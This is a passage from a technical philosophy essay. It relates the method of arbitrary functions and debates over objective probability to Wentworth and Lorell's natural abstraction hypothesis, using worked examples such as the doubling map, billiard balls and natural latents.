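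It weakens her opponents' case less than she suggests. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield calls the probabilities robust to show that they are emergent, meaning novel and robust compared with some other set of behaviours. He writes only that the theorems "hint" at objectively correct probabilities, then explicitly sets the philosophy of probability aside.

The robustness Strevens has in mind concerns how further spins would have turned out, not how a number changes with the density. He identifies the probability with the facts that explain this robustness, so he doesn't need robustness itself to be a form of objectivity.

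### A class containing one spin

De Canson does accept that something is objective if it is the same from every perspective. She takes the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is "invariant under all admissible transformations". In one of his examples, a bottle keeps its shape however someone turns it. In *Objectivity as Independence*, Reutlinger thinks this account has shortcomings and defines scientific objectivity by counterfactual independence instead.

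She considers whether the method could show that red has the same probability in every reference class. A reference class is the group of cases in which we count frequencies. A patient's probability of getting lung cancer depends on whether we count among all patients, smokers or heavy smokers, and the choice seems to reflect the perspective of whoever is asking. But if the speeds in every class of spins had a smooth density, red would have a probability of about one half in all of them.

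But one reference class contains only the spin in question. In that class, the spin's actual speed has probability 1 and every other speed has probability 0. This distribution is not at all smooth, and it makes the probability of red either 0 or 1.

This refutes the claim about every reference class, and requiring larger classes doesn't fix it. The class of all spins that start in red bands could have a million members, and every one would land on red. Strevens's definition avoids both counterexamples because it concerns only "nearly all" long series, and the spins in a series must be connected in space and time, like one person's spins over a lifetime or the spins on one wheel in a week. This leaves invariance across most ordinary series of spins, which is much weaker than invariance across all reference classes.

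An observer's perspective is different from a reference class. Someone who cares only about the next spin, but hasn't measured its speed, can still have a smooth density over speeds. They would have to know the actual speed to have good reason to put all their probability on it. The single-spin class therefore doesn't count against invariance across observers, which Myrvold's definition requires. De Canson doesn't consider this kind of invariance.

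It comes close to the perspective-invariance she accepts, since people with different opinions about the speed have different perspectives on the wheel. But a closer look at a bottle confirms its shape, whereas a precise enough measurement of the speed moves the probability of red from one half to nearly 0 or 1. The invariance holds only among observers who can't measure the speed that precisely. One could call more precise measurements inadmissible, as Myrvold in effect does by considering only the information people can get, but then the objectivity of the one half depends partly on the limits of human measurement.

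It also depends on excluding some observers as unreasonable. De Canson's doctoral thesis, *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020), made a sympathetic case for the view that no coherent credences about the unobserved are more justified than any others. On that view, a density with a peak on every red band is as justified as a smooth one, and there is no privileged class of observers who agree. Her three arguments don't rely on this view, but Myrvold has to reject it.

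De Canson still thinks the method is useful. If the frequencies of speeds are smooth, the method shows that red comes up about half the time, and anyone who ought to match their credences to frequencies should give red a credence of one half. The method can also show experimenters when they can get the same statistics without reproducing the exact starting conditions. For example, someone repeating a long series of coin tosses needn't match the original speeds, but should still record which side started up.

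## How insensitivity could fix a shared summary

Observers with different densities can agree about the probability of red, whether or not anyone calls that probability objective. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires this kind of agreement, but about more than one probability. Under the hypothesis, different minds should find that the same few quantities contain all the information an early state of a system gives about a late one. Wentworth argues for this from chaos, and the method of arbitrary functions can supply a step missing from his argument.

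### Billiard balls in a line

Wentworth imagines a row of balls of radius R on a frictionless table, with their centres a distance L apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row, but the aim is off by a tiny angle Δθ. When the first ball reaches the second, it is about LΔθ to one side, so it strikes off centre and the second ball leaves at an angle of about LΔθ/2R. Each later collision multiplies the error by about L/2R again.

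For small errors the exact factor is L/2R − 1, because the ball travels only L − 2R before the two touch. The errors therefore grow only if the centres are more than two ball diameters apart. If they are ten diameters apart, the factor is 9, and an error of a millionth of a radian grows to about 30 degrees after six collisions, enough for the moving ball to miss its neighbour. A player who aimed a million times more accurately would get only six or seven more collisions. In the interview on AXRP, Wentworth used a rougher figure, a doubling at each collision.

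An observer with any uncertainty about the aim soon has no idea where the balls are. Wentworth claims that the observer's predictions spread out until they are as uncertain as the conserved quantities allow. The collisions lose no energy, so an error in the total energy stays the same size while errors in the angles grow rapidly. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For an ideal gas, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume, which together determine the temperature and pressure. Wentworth concludes that these few numbers summarise everything about the early state that still matters much later.

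The motion is reversible, so no information disappears. But after many collisions, the observer's early measurements give almost no information about the leading digits of the balls' positions alone, and only those digits show up in a coarse measurement. The early measurements still give a lot of information about how the leading digits relate to the digits far behind them. Wentworth compares this to someone who flips two coins in secret and reports only that they match. The report gives one bit of information about the pair and none about either coin alone.

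Chaos doesn't guarantee that the list of surviving quantities is short. If a system with 10²⁴ variables lost only ten million of them, the summary would be useless. Wentworth regards the length of the list as an empirical question. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides from the Topos Institute, argues that short summaries must be fairly common for science to work as it does. That is reasonable evidence, although scientists may have mostly studied systems that have short summaries.

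The larger gap is that the argument depends on some uncertainty about the initial conditions but doesn't specify whose. Two players who know the aim equally well may still assign different probabilities within the remaining range, just as two people with the same ruler may. Growing errors alone can't ensure that their predictions will agree.

### The argument in premises

With the method of arbitrary functions, we can state the argument like this:

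1. For any given values of the conserved quantities, each observer has a density over the initial conditions, and all these densities belong to some class, such as those whose slope never exceeds M.
2. Among the states that share those values, the motion is mixing.
3. Each observer records only coarse facts about the state, using an outcome partition fixed in advance.
4. So, given the conserved quantities, all the observers eventually assign nearly the same probabilities to the late records.
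5. So, given the conserved quantities, an observer's early record says almost nothing about the late one.
6. Each observer can work out the conserved quantities from the early record alone, and also from the late record alone.
7. So, for every observer in the class, the conserved quantities are a summary of what the early record says about the late one.

The least obvious step is from agreement between observers to the claim that early records hardly matter for late probabilities. An observer who reads an early record discards the starting points that don't fit it and rescales the density over the rest, which gives another density. If the late probabilities hardly depend on which density an observer has, reading the early record hardly changes them.

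In symbols, let μ be the invariant distribution for given values of the conserved quantities, and let P be an observer's own distribution, which has a density relative to μ. For any early region A and late region B, mixing implies that

P(in A at the start and in B after n steps) → P(A) × μ(B)

Werndl interprets mixing as approximate irrelevance between events whose probabilities come from μ. Here the same irrelevance holds for an observer who started with some other density. Discarding the points outside A leaves a jump in the density at the edge of A, so the new density may exceed a limit on its slope there. The probabilities still converge to the same values, but a bound on how fast they converge has to allow for such jumps.

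Some of the premises are better supported than others. The doubts about which densities are reasonable apply here as much as to roulette. Mixing has been proved for idealised hard balls, but the theorem does not establish how long it takes. The records have to be coarse because reversible motion never removes the finest differences between two densities.

The premises also determine which conserved quantities belong in the summary. On a flat torus, where balls that leave through one side re-enter through the opposite side, mixing requires us to fix the total momentum as well as the energy, so the summary must include momentum. In a rectangular box, the walls keep changing the momentum, so the summary doesn't include it. If the table is round and the balls are perfectly smooth, the wall always pushes straight towards the centre, so the balls' total angular momentum about the centre never changes.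 A summary of only energy, number and area would then leave out a quantity that links the early state to the late one.

### Two observers and a conserved number

We can check the argument exactly in a small model. The state consists of a quantity E that never changes and a number x between 0 and 1 that the doubling map updates at each step. An observer first records E and the string a, the first k binary digits of x. After n steps, the observer records E again and the string b, the first k binary digits of the current x. Each step deletes the first binary digit of x, so b consists of digits n + 1 to n + k of the starting x. Suppose that n is at least k, so that a and b come from separate parts of the starting x.

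The observer may have a different density for x at each value of E, as long as its slope never exceeds M. We want to show that

the sum over all a and b of |P(a,b|E) − P(a|E) P(b|E)| ≤ M/2ⁿ

The first n digits divide the line into 2ⁿ cells of equal width, so all the numbers in a cell have the same a. Within each cell, each of the 2ᵏ possible strings b takes up an equal share of the width. If the density were flat within every cell, each b would have probability 1/2ᵏ whatever a was, and the two records would be exactly independent given E.

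The actual density isn't flat, but at any point it differs from the cell's average by at most M/2ⁿ⁺¹, as in the earlier proof that the doubling map flattens densities. The whole line has length 1, and therefore

the sum over all a and b of |P(a,b|E) − P(a|E)/2ᵏ| ≤ M/2ⁿ⁺¹

If we ignore a, the same inequality shows that the probabilities P(b|E) differ from 1/2ᵏ by at most M/2ⁿ⁺¹ in total. Replacing 1/2ᵏ with P(b|E) therefore adds at most another M/2ⁿ⁺¹, which gives the bound we wanted. This bound doesn't depend on the number of recorded digits, provided that the observer waits at least as many steps as there are digits.

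For an observer with the density 2x, the slope is 2 and the sum is exactly 1/(4 × 2ⁿ), an eighth of the bound. After ten steps the sum is 0.00024, whether the observer records one digit or ten. An observer with the mirror-image density, 2(1 − x), gets the same figure. Suppose each observer records ten digits, E can be either low or high, and the two observers also disagree about E.

| | First observer | Second observer |
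|---|---|---|
| Density for x at either value of E | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Probability that E is high | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability that x starts in the left half | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability that x is in the left half after ten steps | 0.49976 | 0.50024 |
| Mutual information between early and late records | 0.47 bits | 0.88 bits |
| The same, once E is known | under 0.000001 bits | under 0.000001 bits |

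The two observers disagree about how much information the early record gives about the late one. Nearly all of that information is about E, and the second observer starts out less certain of E, so learns more from the early record. In the example of the machine that stamped two coins, the prior over the machine's setting likewise changed the amount of mutual information but not the variable that accounted for it. Here, both observers find that E accounts for all but a millionth of a bit.

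The doubling map will never bring the observers' probabilities for E closer together, though a single reading of E would. Much better instruments wouldn't change the summary either. They would only add a few more steps before E was the only information an observer could use.

Wentworth and Lorell describe a similar case in which the motion is random from the start. They consider a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over T steps while the rest is approximately ergodic, they expect the constant component to be the summary that links the first state to the state T steps later.

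Two observers who accept such a chain already share its transition probabilities. The doubling model has no transition probabilities until someone supplies a density, because the starting number already contains the next digit. But after enough steps, every observer whose density has a slope below M assigns nearly equal probabilities to 0 and 1 as the next digit, whatever the last k digits were. Their records then behave like the same Markov chain, so the method of arbitrary functions derives the shared transition probabilities that the example assumes.

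### What makes a summary natural

In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, a latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, such as an early record and a late one. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

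A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. Given a die's bias, two short runs of rolls are independent, but neither run is enough to determine the bias. The colour of a bicycle frame can be clear from any small patch of it in a photograph, but neighbouring patches share much more than colour, so they aren't independent given the colour.

Real summaries usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information between them once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when only one part is known.

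The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and that Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so we can calculate it either as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂). Once Λ is known, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent, yet they are always equal. Two independent variables can always be equal only if neither of them varies, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

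A natural latent is therefore the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, since every other such summary determines it. It is also the largest summary that each part determines.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that she can calculate her summary from whatever Bob uses to make the parts independent. Bob might use X₁ or X₂, since the parts are independent once either one is known. Alice's summary must therefore be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her summary also makes the parts independent, it is natural.

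An exact natural latent exists only when some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds and the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value. A conservation law can supply the equation, as when the early energy always equals the late energy. Mixing then has to remove any other dependence between the parts.

### Checking the conserved number

In the doubling model, we can compare E with other possible summaries. Suppose the observer isn't sure which of several possible values of E is correct.

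| Summary | Are the records independent given it? | Does the early record determine it? | Does the late record determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether E is above its middle value | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | Almost exactly | Yes | Yes |
| E and the first digit of the starting number | Almost exactly | Yes | No |
| E and every digit of the starting number | Yes | No | No |

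Only E meets both conditions. For each of the two observers above, E's redundancy error is zero and its mediation error is under a millionth of a bit. By the theorem, any variable that either observer could use to make the records exactly independent must determine E. And any other variable that each record fully determines can contain at most a millionth of a bit of information that isn't in E.

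The observers don't need to read E exactly. Suppose their readings have bell-curve errors, and they divide the range of E into equal bins and record only the bin each reading falls into. If the bins are 100 times as wide as the standard deviation of the errors, the early and late bins match about 99% of the time, and knowing one bin leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the other. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from values of E near the edge of a bin, just as most of the uncertainty about the median coin flip came from biases close to one half.

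An older version of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition, which defines what Wentworth and Lorell call a stochastic natural latent. It requires only that, given one part, the other adds no information about Λ. Suppose E is a whole number and Λ is E plus a random fraction unrelated to x. Neither record contains information about the fraction, so neither determines Λ, but Λ still meets the weaker condition. Dropping the fraction leaves E, which meets the stronger condition.

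Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a repair is always possible with only a modest loss of accuracy. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in 2025, but one step was invalid. A new proof followed in August 2026, and the proof checker Lean verified it. It showed that for two parts with finitely many possible values, some summary that meets the stronger condition has total errors at most 1,771 times those of the stochastic one. Others soon reduced the factor to below 7, and an example shows that it can't be as low as 2. So if the weaker conditions hold to within 0.01 bits, the stronger ones can hold to within 0.07 bits. The original factor would have guaranteed only nearly 18 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

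### Two parts of a gas at the same moment

The doubling model compares one time with another, but many everyday concepts connect things in different places. In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, the two parts are well-separated chunks of gas at the same moment, and the summary is the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make the chunks' molecular details independent given the temperature.

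Insensitivity can support that expectation. Coarse facts about two chunks together form a coarse fact about the whole gas. If the gas is mixing at each energy, every observer whose initial probabilities have a density eventually assigns the two chunks the same joint probabilities, those given by the invariant distribution. Whether the chunks are independent given the energy then depends only on that distribution.

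We can calculate the answer for hard balls, whose energy is all kinetic. Take two groups of balls, each a thousandth of the gas. If the total energy is fixed, extra energy in one group leaves slightly less for the other, so their energies have a correlation of about −0.001, which is less than a millionth of a bit of mutual information. If a group contains 10²⁰ balls, its energy gives the average energy per ball in the whole gas to about one part in 12 billion. The total energy therefore very nearly meets the mediation condition for the groups' energies, and each group very nearly determines the total. An observer who records the average energy in bins much wider than this error will nearly always assign both groups to the same bin.

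### Two observers who make different predictions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two agents assumes that both make identical predictions, a condition called Agreement on Observables. The two observers of the doubling model do not meet it.

The two observers still end up with the same summary, because the theorem about mediation and redundancy applies to each of them. Under either observer's probabilities, whatever makes the records independent determines E. If each observer uses a natural latent, both latents are equivalent to E, apart from small errors, so either observer can translate the other's. The translation doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, since both observers read E from the records in the same way.

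For systems like this one, insensitivity can replace the assumption that two observers make identical predictions. They need only have densities in the same class and give non-negligible probability to the same values of E. The second condition matters because an error in bits is an average over the observer's own probabilities. If the second observer gave some value of E a probability of one in a billion, merging it with a more likely value would add only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits to that observer's error. The second observer's summary might then omit a distinction that the first observer uses all the time.

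*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* takes another approach to the problem of shared categories. It concerns a customer and a bartender who are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised minds that look for short computer programs to reproduce their data. They need to sort the world into roughly the same categories before they can communicate. This version of the theory uses program lengths instead of a probability distribution, so the two minds don't have to start with the same predictions.

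The observers in the doubling model could each watch a different run, with a different starting number and a different value of E, and would still find that E connected their early records to their late ones. They need to share only the way x and E change, and a limit on how steep their densities can be.

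## Choices that remain for an observer to make

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about a gas as a human scientist, because its measurements would have limited precision too. Whether the gas is mixing does not depend on the observer. But the observer still has to choose a prior and decide what to record and how long to wait, and some of these choices change the summary.

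### Fifty unknown bits

Wentworth supports his claim with an example that involves no physics. A function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and a separate coin flip has decided the output for each possible input. Someone knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits. That leaves 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and almost exactly half of them give the output 1, so the 999,950 known bits provide less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output.

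Almost all functions with many inputs behave like this. Voting functions, which add up the inputs and return the majority, are an exception. If a million votes are fair coin flips, 50 missing votes could change the result only about 4% of the time. The energy of a gas is similar. It is a sum over many molecules, so a few unknown terms hardly affect it.

The calculation for the random function treats the 2⁵⁰ remaining inputs as equally likely, which is a choice of prior. An observer could instead give each input x its own probability p(x). For a randomly chosen function, the probability of the output 1 then typically differs from one half by about

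½ √(the sum of p(x)² over all possible inputs)

With equal probabilities, this is about 0.000000015. For an observer who thinks each unknown bit is 90% likely to be 0, it is still only 0.0035. But an observer who is 99% sure of each bit gives one input a probability of 0.605, so their probability for the output 1 is either at least 0.605 or at most 0.395.

Many different priors therefore lead to nearly the same prediction. As with the roulette wheel, though, it matters whether we choose the prior or the function first. Once the function is fixed, someone could spread all their probability evenly over the inputs that give 1, of which there are more than 500 trillion, and be certain that the output will be 1. Limited precision doesn't rule out such a prior, even for a superintelligence.

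### What to record

The argument works only for coarse records, and the summary can depend on how coarse they are. In the baker's map, for example, each step moves the first binary digit of the horizontal coordinate to the front of the vertical one. After 20 steps, the first ten digits of the original horizontal coordinate are digits 11 to 20 of the vertical coordinate, in reverse order. An observer who can measure ten digits of the vertical coordinate learns nothing about them, but one who can measure 20 can read them all, so the second observer's summary must include them. After another ten steps, the second observer cannot read them either.

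In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Martín Soto suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle might have no use for the concept. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise what early measurements reveal about that particle's later position, because chaos makes better predictions impossible without extremely precise data. Soto objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone locate the particle.

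They are both right. If an early record and a late record are independent given the energy, then the early record is also independent, given the energy, of anything we can calculate from the late one. A narrower question can therefore make part of the summary unnecessary, but it never requires adding to it. If we already know the size of the box, early measurements give no information about where the particle will be much later, so the smallest summary for that question is empty. Wentworth accepted a similar exception for someone interested only in the tenth binary digit of the particle's position.

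He also argued that observers don't get to choose which large-scale facts to track, because their instruments determine what they can distinguish. But observers with different instruments may then have different summaries, as Wentworth agreed. Suppose two people study sealed tanks of known volume that contain helium and argon. One has a thermometer and a pressure gauge and can work out the number of atoms. The other also has a scale and can work out how many are argon, since an argon atom weighs about ten times as much as a helium atom. Both numbers are conserved, but only the second person's summary includes the number of argon atoms.

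If the first person bought a scale, they could add this proportion without changing the rest of their summary. Soto made a similar point about thermal cameras, which let people study infrared light that they cannot see. Observers who keep building instruments may therefore end up with similar summaries even if they start with different senses. Soto found this plausible but wanted more quantitative arguments for it.

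New instruments can also change how people classify things. On AXRP, Filan asked whether people had used the wrong abstraction when they called whales fish. Wentworth replied that it is still more useful to think of a whale as a fish when considering its body shape, and as a mammal when considering its genome and metabolism. Since biologists learned to read genomes, classifying whales as mammals has helped them with many more questions.

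A conserved quantity can be hard to observe. A commenter on *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* imagined a row of fair coins in which each step turns over a random but even number of coins, so whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes. Another commenter replied that this constant property links the early row to the late row just as energy does for a gas. That is true if both records include every coin. But if an observer sees only 99 of 100 coins, those 99 give no information about whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Two such records taken far enough apart would share no information, and the observer's summary would be empty. By contrast, missing one molecule hardly affects an estimate of a gas's energy.

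A record may also contain information about a quantity in a form that nobody can decode. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that encrypting a message in a practically unbreakable way doesn't reduce its mutual information with the original. The premise that observers can work out the energy from their records therefore assumes both that the records contain the information and that the observers can do the necessary calculation.

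### Cells, coordinates and shared data

One objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that physics doesn't determine how to group microscopic states. Boltzmann's entropy, for example, depends on the size of the cells into which we divide phase space, though this particular choice makes little difference. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates, so if we halve every side of the cells for a gas of N molecules, each cell splits into 2⁶ᴺ smaller ones. This raises the entropy of every large-scale condition by the same amount, so the differences between conditions stay the same. The gas also conserves the same quantities whatever cells we use.

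The choice of variables is a more serious problem. In an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, two particles are always on the same side of some point, so the position of one gives information about the position of the other. But we could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which may be independent. For example, if the two positions jointly follow a bell curve with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, they have 1.2 bits of mutual information, while the centre of mass and the separation have none.

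Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. The critics were not convinced, since physicists often describe groups of particles by their centre of mass. Comparing early records with late ones mostly avoids the problem, because an instrument takes each reading at a particular time. Someone could define a variable as the late energy minus the early energy, which would always be zero, but they would need both records to calculate it.

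Observers may also agree because they started with similar priors, which is a simpler explanation than insensitivity to the prior. Current AI systems learn largely from photographs, text and measurements that people chose to record, so two systems that use the same concepts may have learned similar priors from similar data. A test of insensitivity would need observers who began with different priors.

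### Beliefs about conserved quantities

Wentworth expects the superintelligence to measure the energy of the gas and then use a Boltzmann distribution. This distribution gives each microscopic state a probability proportional to e^(−energy/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. For a gas of 10²⁰ atoms with only kinetic energy, it implies that the observer knows the total energy to about one part in 12 billion. A thermometer accurate to 0.1% leaves more than ten million times as much uncertainty about the energy.

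The Boltzmann distribution still predicts the motion of individual atoms at a given temperature very well. But it does not represent what an observer with an ordinary thermometer should believe about the total energy of an isolated gas. That belief depends on the observer's prior and the thermometer, and mixing has no effect on it.

How much information an early energy reading gives about a late one also depends on the instrument's precision. If the observer starts out very unsure of the energy, each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 bits. So even observers who all use energy as their summary can get different answers for how much information about a gas survives.

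A defender of natural abstractions can reply that minds need to share the variable, not the number of bits. This works if every observer keeps every conserved quantity, but an observer who tolerates small errors may leave some out. Suppose smooth balls move on a round table and may have started with an overall rotation, which they would keep. One observer gives rotation a probability of 50%, so the early and late records share one bit of information about whether the balls rotate. Another gives it 0.1%, which reduces the figure to 0.011 bits. If both ignore anything below 0.05 bits, only the first includes rotation in the summary. Seeing the balls rotate would quickly change the second observer's mind, but until then their different priors give them different summaries.

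### When and where to look

Many useful features last for a while but not forever. We can add one to the doubling model, alongside the constant E and the changing x. Let F be a two-position switch that flips whenever the first ten binary digits of x are 1000000000. If x has a flat density, this happens on average once every 1,024 steps. The table assumes that the observer initially considers both positions of F equally likely.

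| Steps between records | Probability that F is in its original position | Information the early F gives about the late F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.92 bits |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.56 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.568 | 0.014 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | under 10⁻¹⁷ bits |

F is nearly as good a summary as E after ten steps and useless after 10,000. After 100 steps, neither including F in the summary nor leaving it out comes close to meeting both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. If the observer leaves F out, the records still have 0.56 bits of mutual information that E doesn't account for. If the observer includes the early value of F, someone with only the late record is left with 0.44 bits of uncertainty about it.

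Similarly, the temperature of a cup of tea helps to predict how hot the tea will be in five minutes, but not how hot it will be tomorrow. Chan, Lang and Jenner make the same point about distance, noting that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so theorems about infinite distance may miss the summaries people actually use. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed results for finite distances.

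The abstraction can also depend on direction. On AXRP, Filan described a house with one antenna beaming out *The Simpsons* and another beaming out something else, such as the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that each direction could have its own abstraction. Only the air along the first beam contains a great deal of information about the episode.

The natural summary of a system depends on when and where the observer will use it. Choosing a time and place is less arbitrary than choosing a prior, because two observers can state their choices and compare their answers. But they also need to know how quickly details disappear. No theorem gives this rate for a real gas, and a roulette ball lands soon enough that its early speed is still useful for predicting where it will land.

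### Different statistics, same summary

Observers will agree about both late frequencies and the summary if there is a limit on how steep their densities can be. Without that limit, they may agree about one and not the other. Suppose four observers of the doubling model each record E and the first ten binary digits of x, then record both again after 20 steps.

| Belief about the binary digits of x | Probability that x is in the left half at the end | Information between the records, given E | Summary |
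|---|---|---|---|
| x has the density 2x | 0.50 | almost none | E |
| Independent, each 0 with probability 0.7 | 0.70 | none | E |
| Independent, each 0 with probability 0.7 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | E and the bias |
| The first ten digits repeat forever | 0.50 | about 10 bits | E and the first ten digits |

The observer who is sure of a 70% bias will always disagree with the smooth observer about how often x is in the left half. But the first observer also thinks the digits are independent, so early digits give no information about late ones. Given E, the two records are exactly independent, and the two observers have the same summary.

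An observer who is unsure of the bias can learn about it from the early record. For example, eight 0s and two 1s make a bias of 0.7 about 160 times as likely as one of 0.3, which changes the prediction for the late digits. Given both E and the bias, the records are independent again. Ten digits leave an average of 0.32 bits of uncertainty about the bias, but a hundred leave less than 0.0002. With records that long, the bias almost perfectly meets both conditions for a natural latent.

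The smooth observer doesn't need this extra variable, because that observer is already certain that half the digits are 0s in the long run. So the two observers have different concepts, although at the start both assign a probability of one half to the system being in the left half at a late time.

The observer who expects the digits to repeat also gives the left half a probability of about one half. But this observer expects the late record to be identical to the early one, so the summary must include all ten early digits. Checking only how often x ends up in the left half would not reveal this disagreement. The observers would have to compare early and late records from the same runs.

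Frequencies depend only on the probabilities of the late records, while a summary depends on how the early and late records are related. Observers can agree on E even if they assign different probabilities to the late digits, as long as each considers the early digits irrelevant to the late ones once E is known. This condition is weaker than assuming a smooth density, which also fixes the late probabilities.

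Believing that the digits repeat can be reasonable. For example, if someone types in a whole number of 1,023rds and a computer keeps doubling it using exact fractions, the digits repeat in blocks of ten. But the belief would be very strange for a measured length or speed. A tiny independent error in the starting number would remove a bias in its digits and also break almost all connection between the early and late records.

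### Genes, writing and locked houses

Chaos is a poor explanation for many of the things people care about. One objection to Wentworth's argument was that genes can have almost any effect on a person, yet noise does not erase them, because the body stores and copies them digitally. Another was that people deliberately resist chaos. For example, wind and water can easily move a loose object outdoors, but someone who wants to keep it can lock it up at home.

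Wentworth replied that genes are valid abstractions, since a summary can describe a small part of a system. He also accepted that chaos in physical systems does not account for all human abstractions, but maintained that his more general idea, information relevant far away, accounts for them all.

In terms of the doubling model, a gene resembles F but changes much more slowly. If each copying changes a given letter of DNA with a probability of one in 100 million, the original letter survives 1,000 copyings with a probability of 0.99999. Observers could disagree about the details of molecular motion and still agree that the letter will probably survive. But any disagreement about which letter was there at the start also persists, and they can resolve it only by examining the DNA.

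The resulting summary can also be very long. Three numbers are enough to summarize an ideal gas, but the human genome has about three billion letters. Whether a DNA sequence helps to predict anything far away also depends on what else exists. When there are many similar trees, the DNA of one helps to predict the DNA of others. Wentworth gives the example of a tree that is the only thing left after the Earth is destroyed. Much of its DNA would no longer predict anything elsewhere, so that DNA would no longer be a natural abstraction.

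Preventing or reversing changes in a system can make predictions insensitive to an observer's initial beliefs without any mixing, as friction does for a pendulum. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, people with very different beliefs about this morning's temperature will make the same prediction for tonight, because they need to know only the thermostat's setting. To predict next month's temperature, they would also need to know whether the owner plans to change the setting.

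Beliefs about plans are harder to constrain than beliefs about speeds. An unsteady hand makes neighbouring speeds about equally likely, but nothing comparable makes an owner about as likely to plan to keep a vase as to plan to sell it. Two observers could reasonably disagree about which plan is more likely, and therefore about where the vase will probably be later.

The accuracy of written documents raises a further difficulty. The number of letters in a document is easy to check and can affect what happens later. But if the document describes an ancient event for which no other evidence survives, its accuracy may have no predictable effect on anything. People still understand what it would mean for the document to be accurate. Wentworth replied that such concepts concern how well a model matches the world, so they require models of other models. He expects information relevant far away to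 explain these concepts too. The method of arbitrary functions can't yet support that expectation, because it requires an equation of motion and a range of initial conditions, and nobody has specified either for the accuracy of a historical document.
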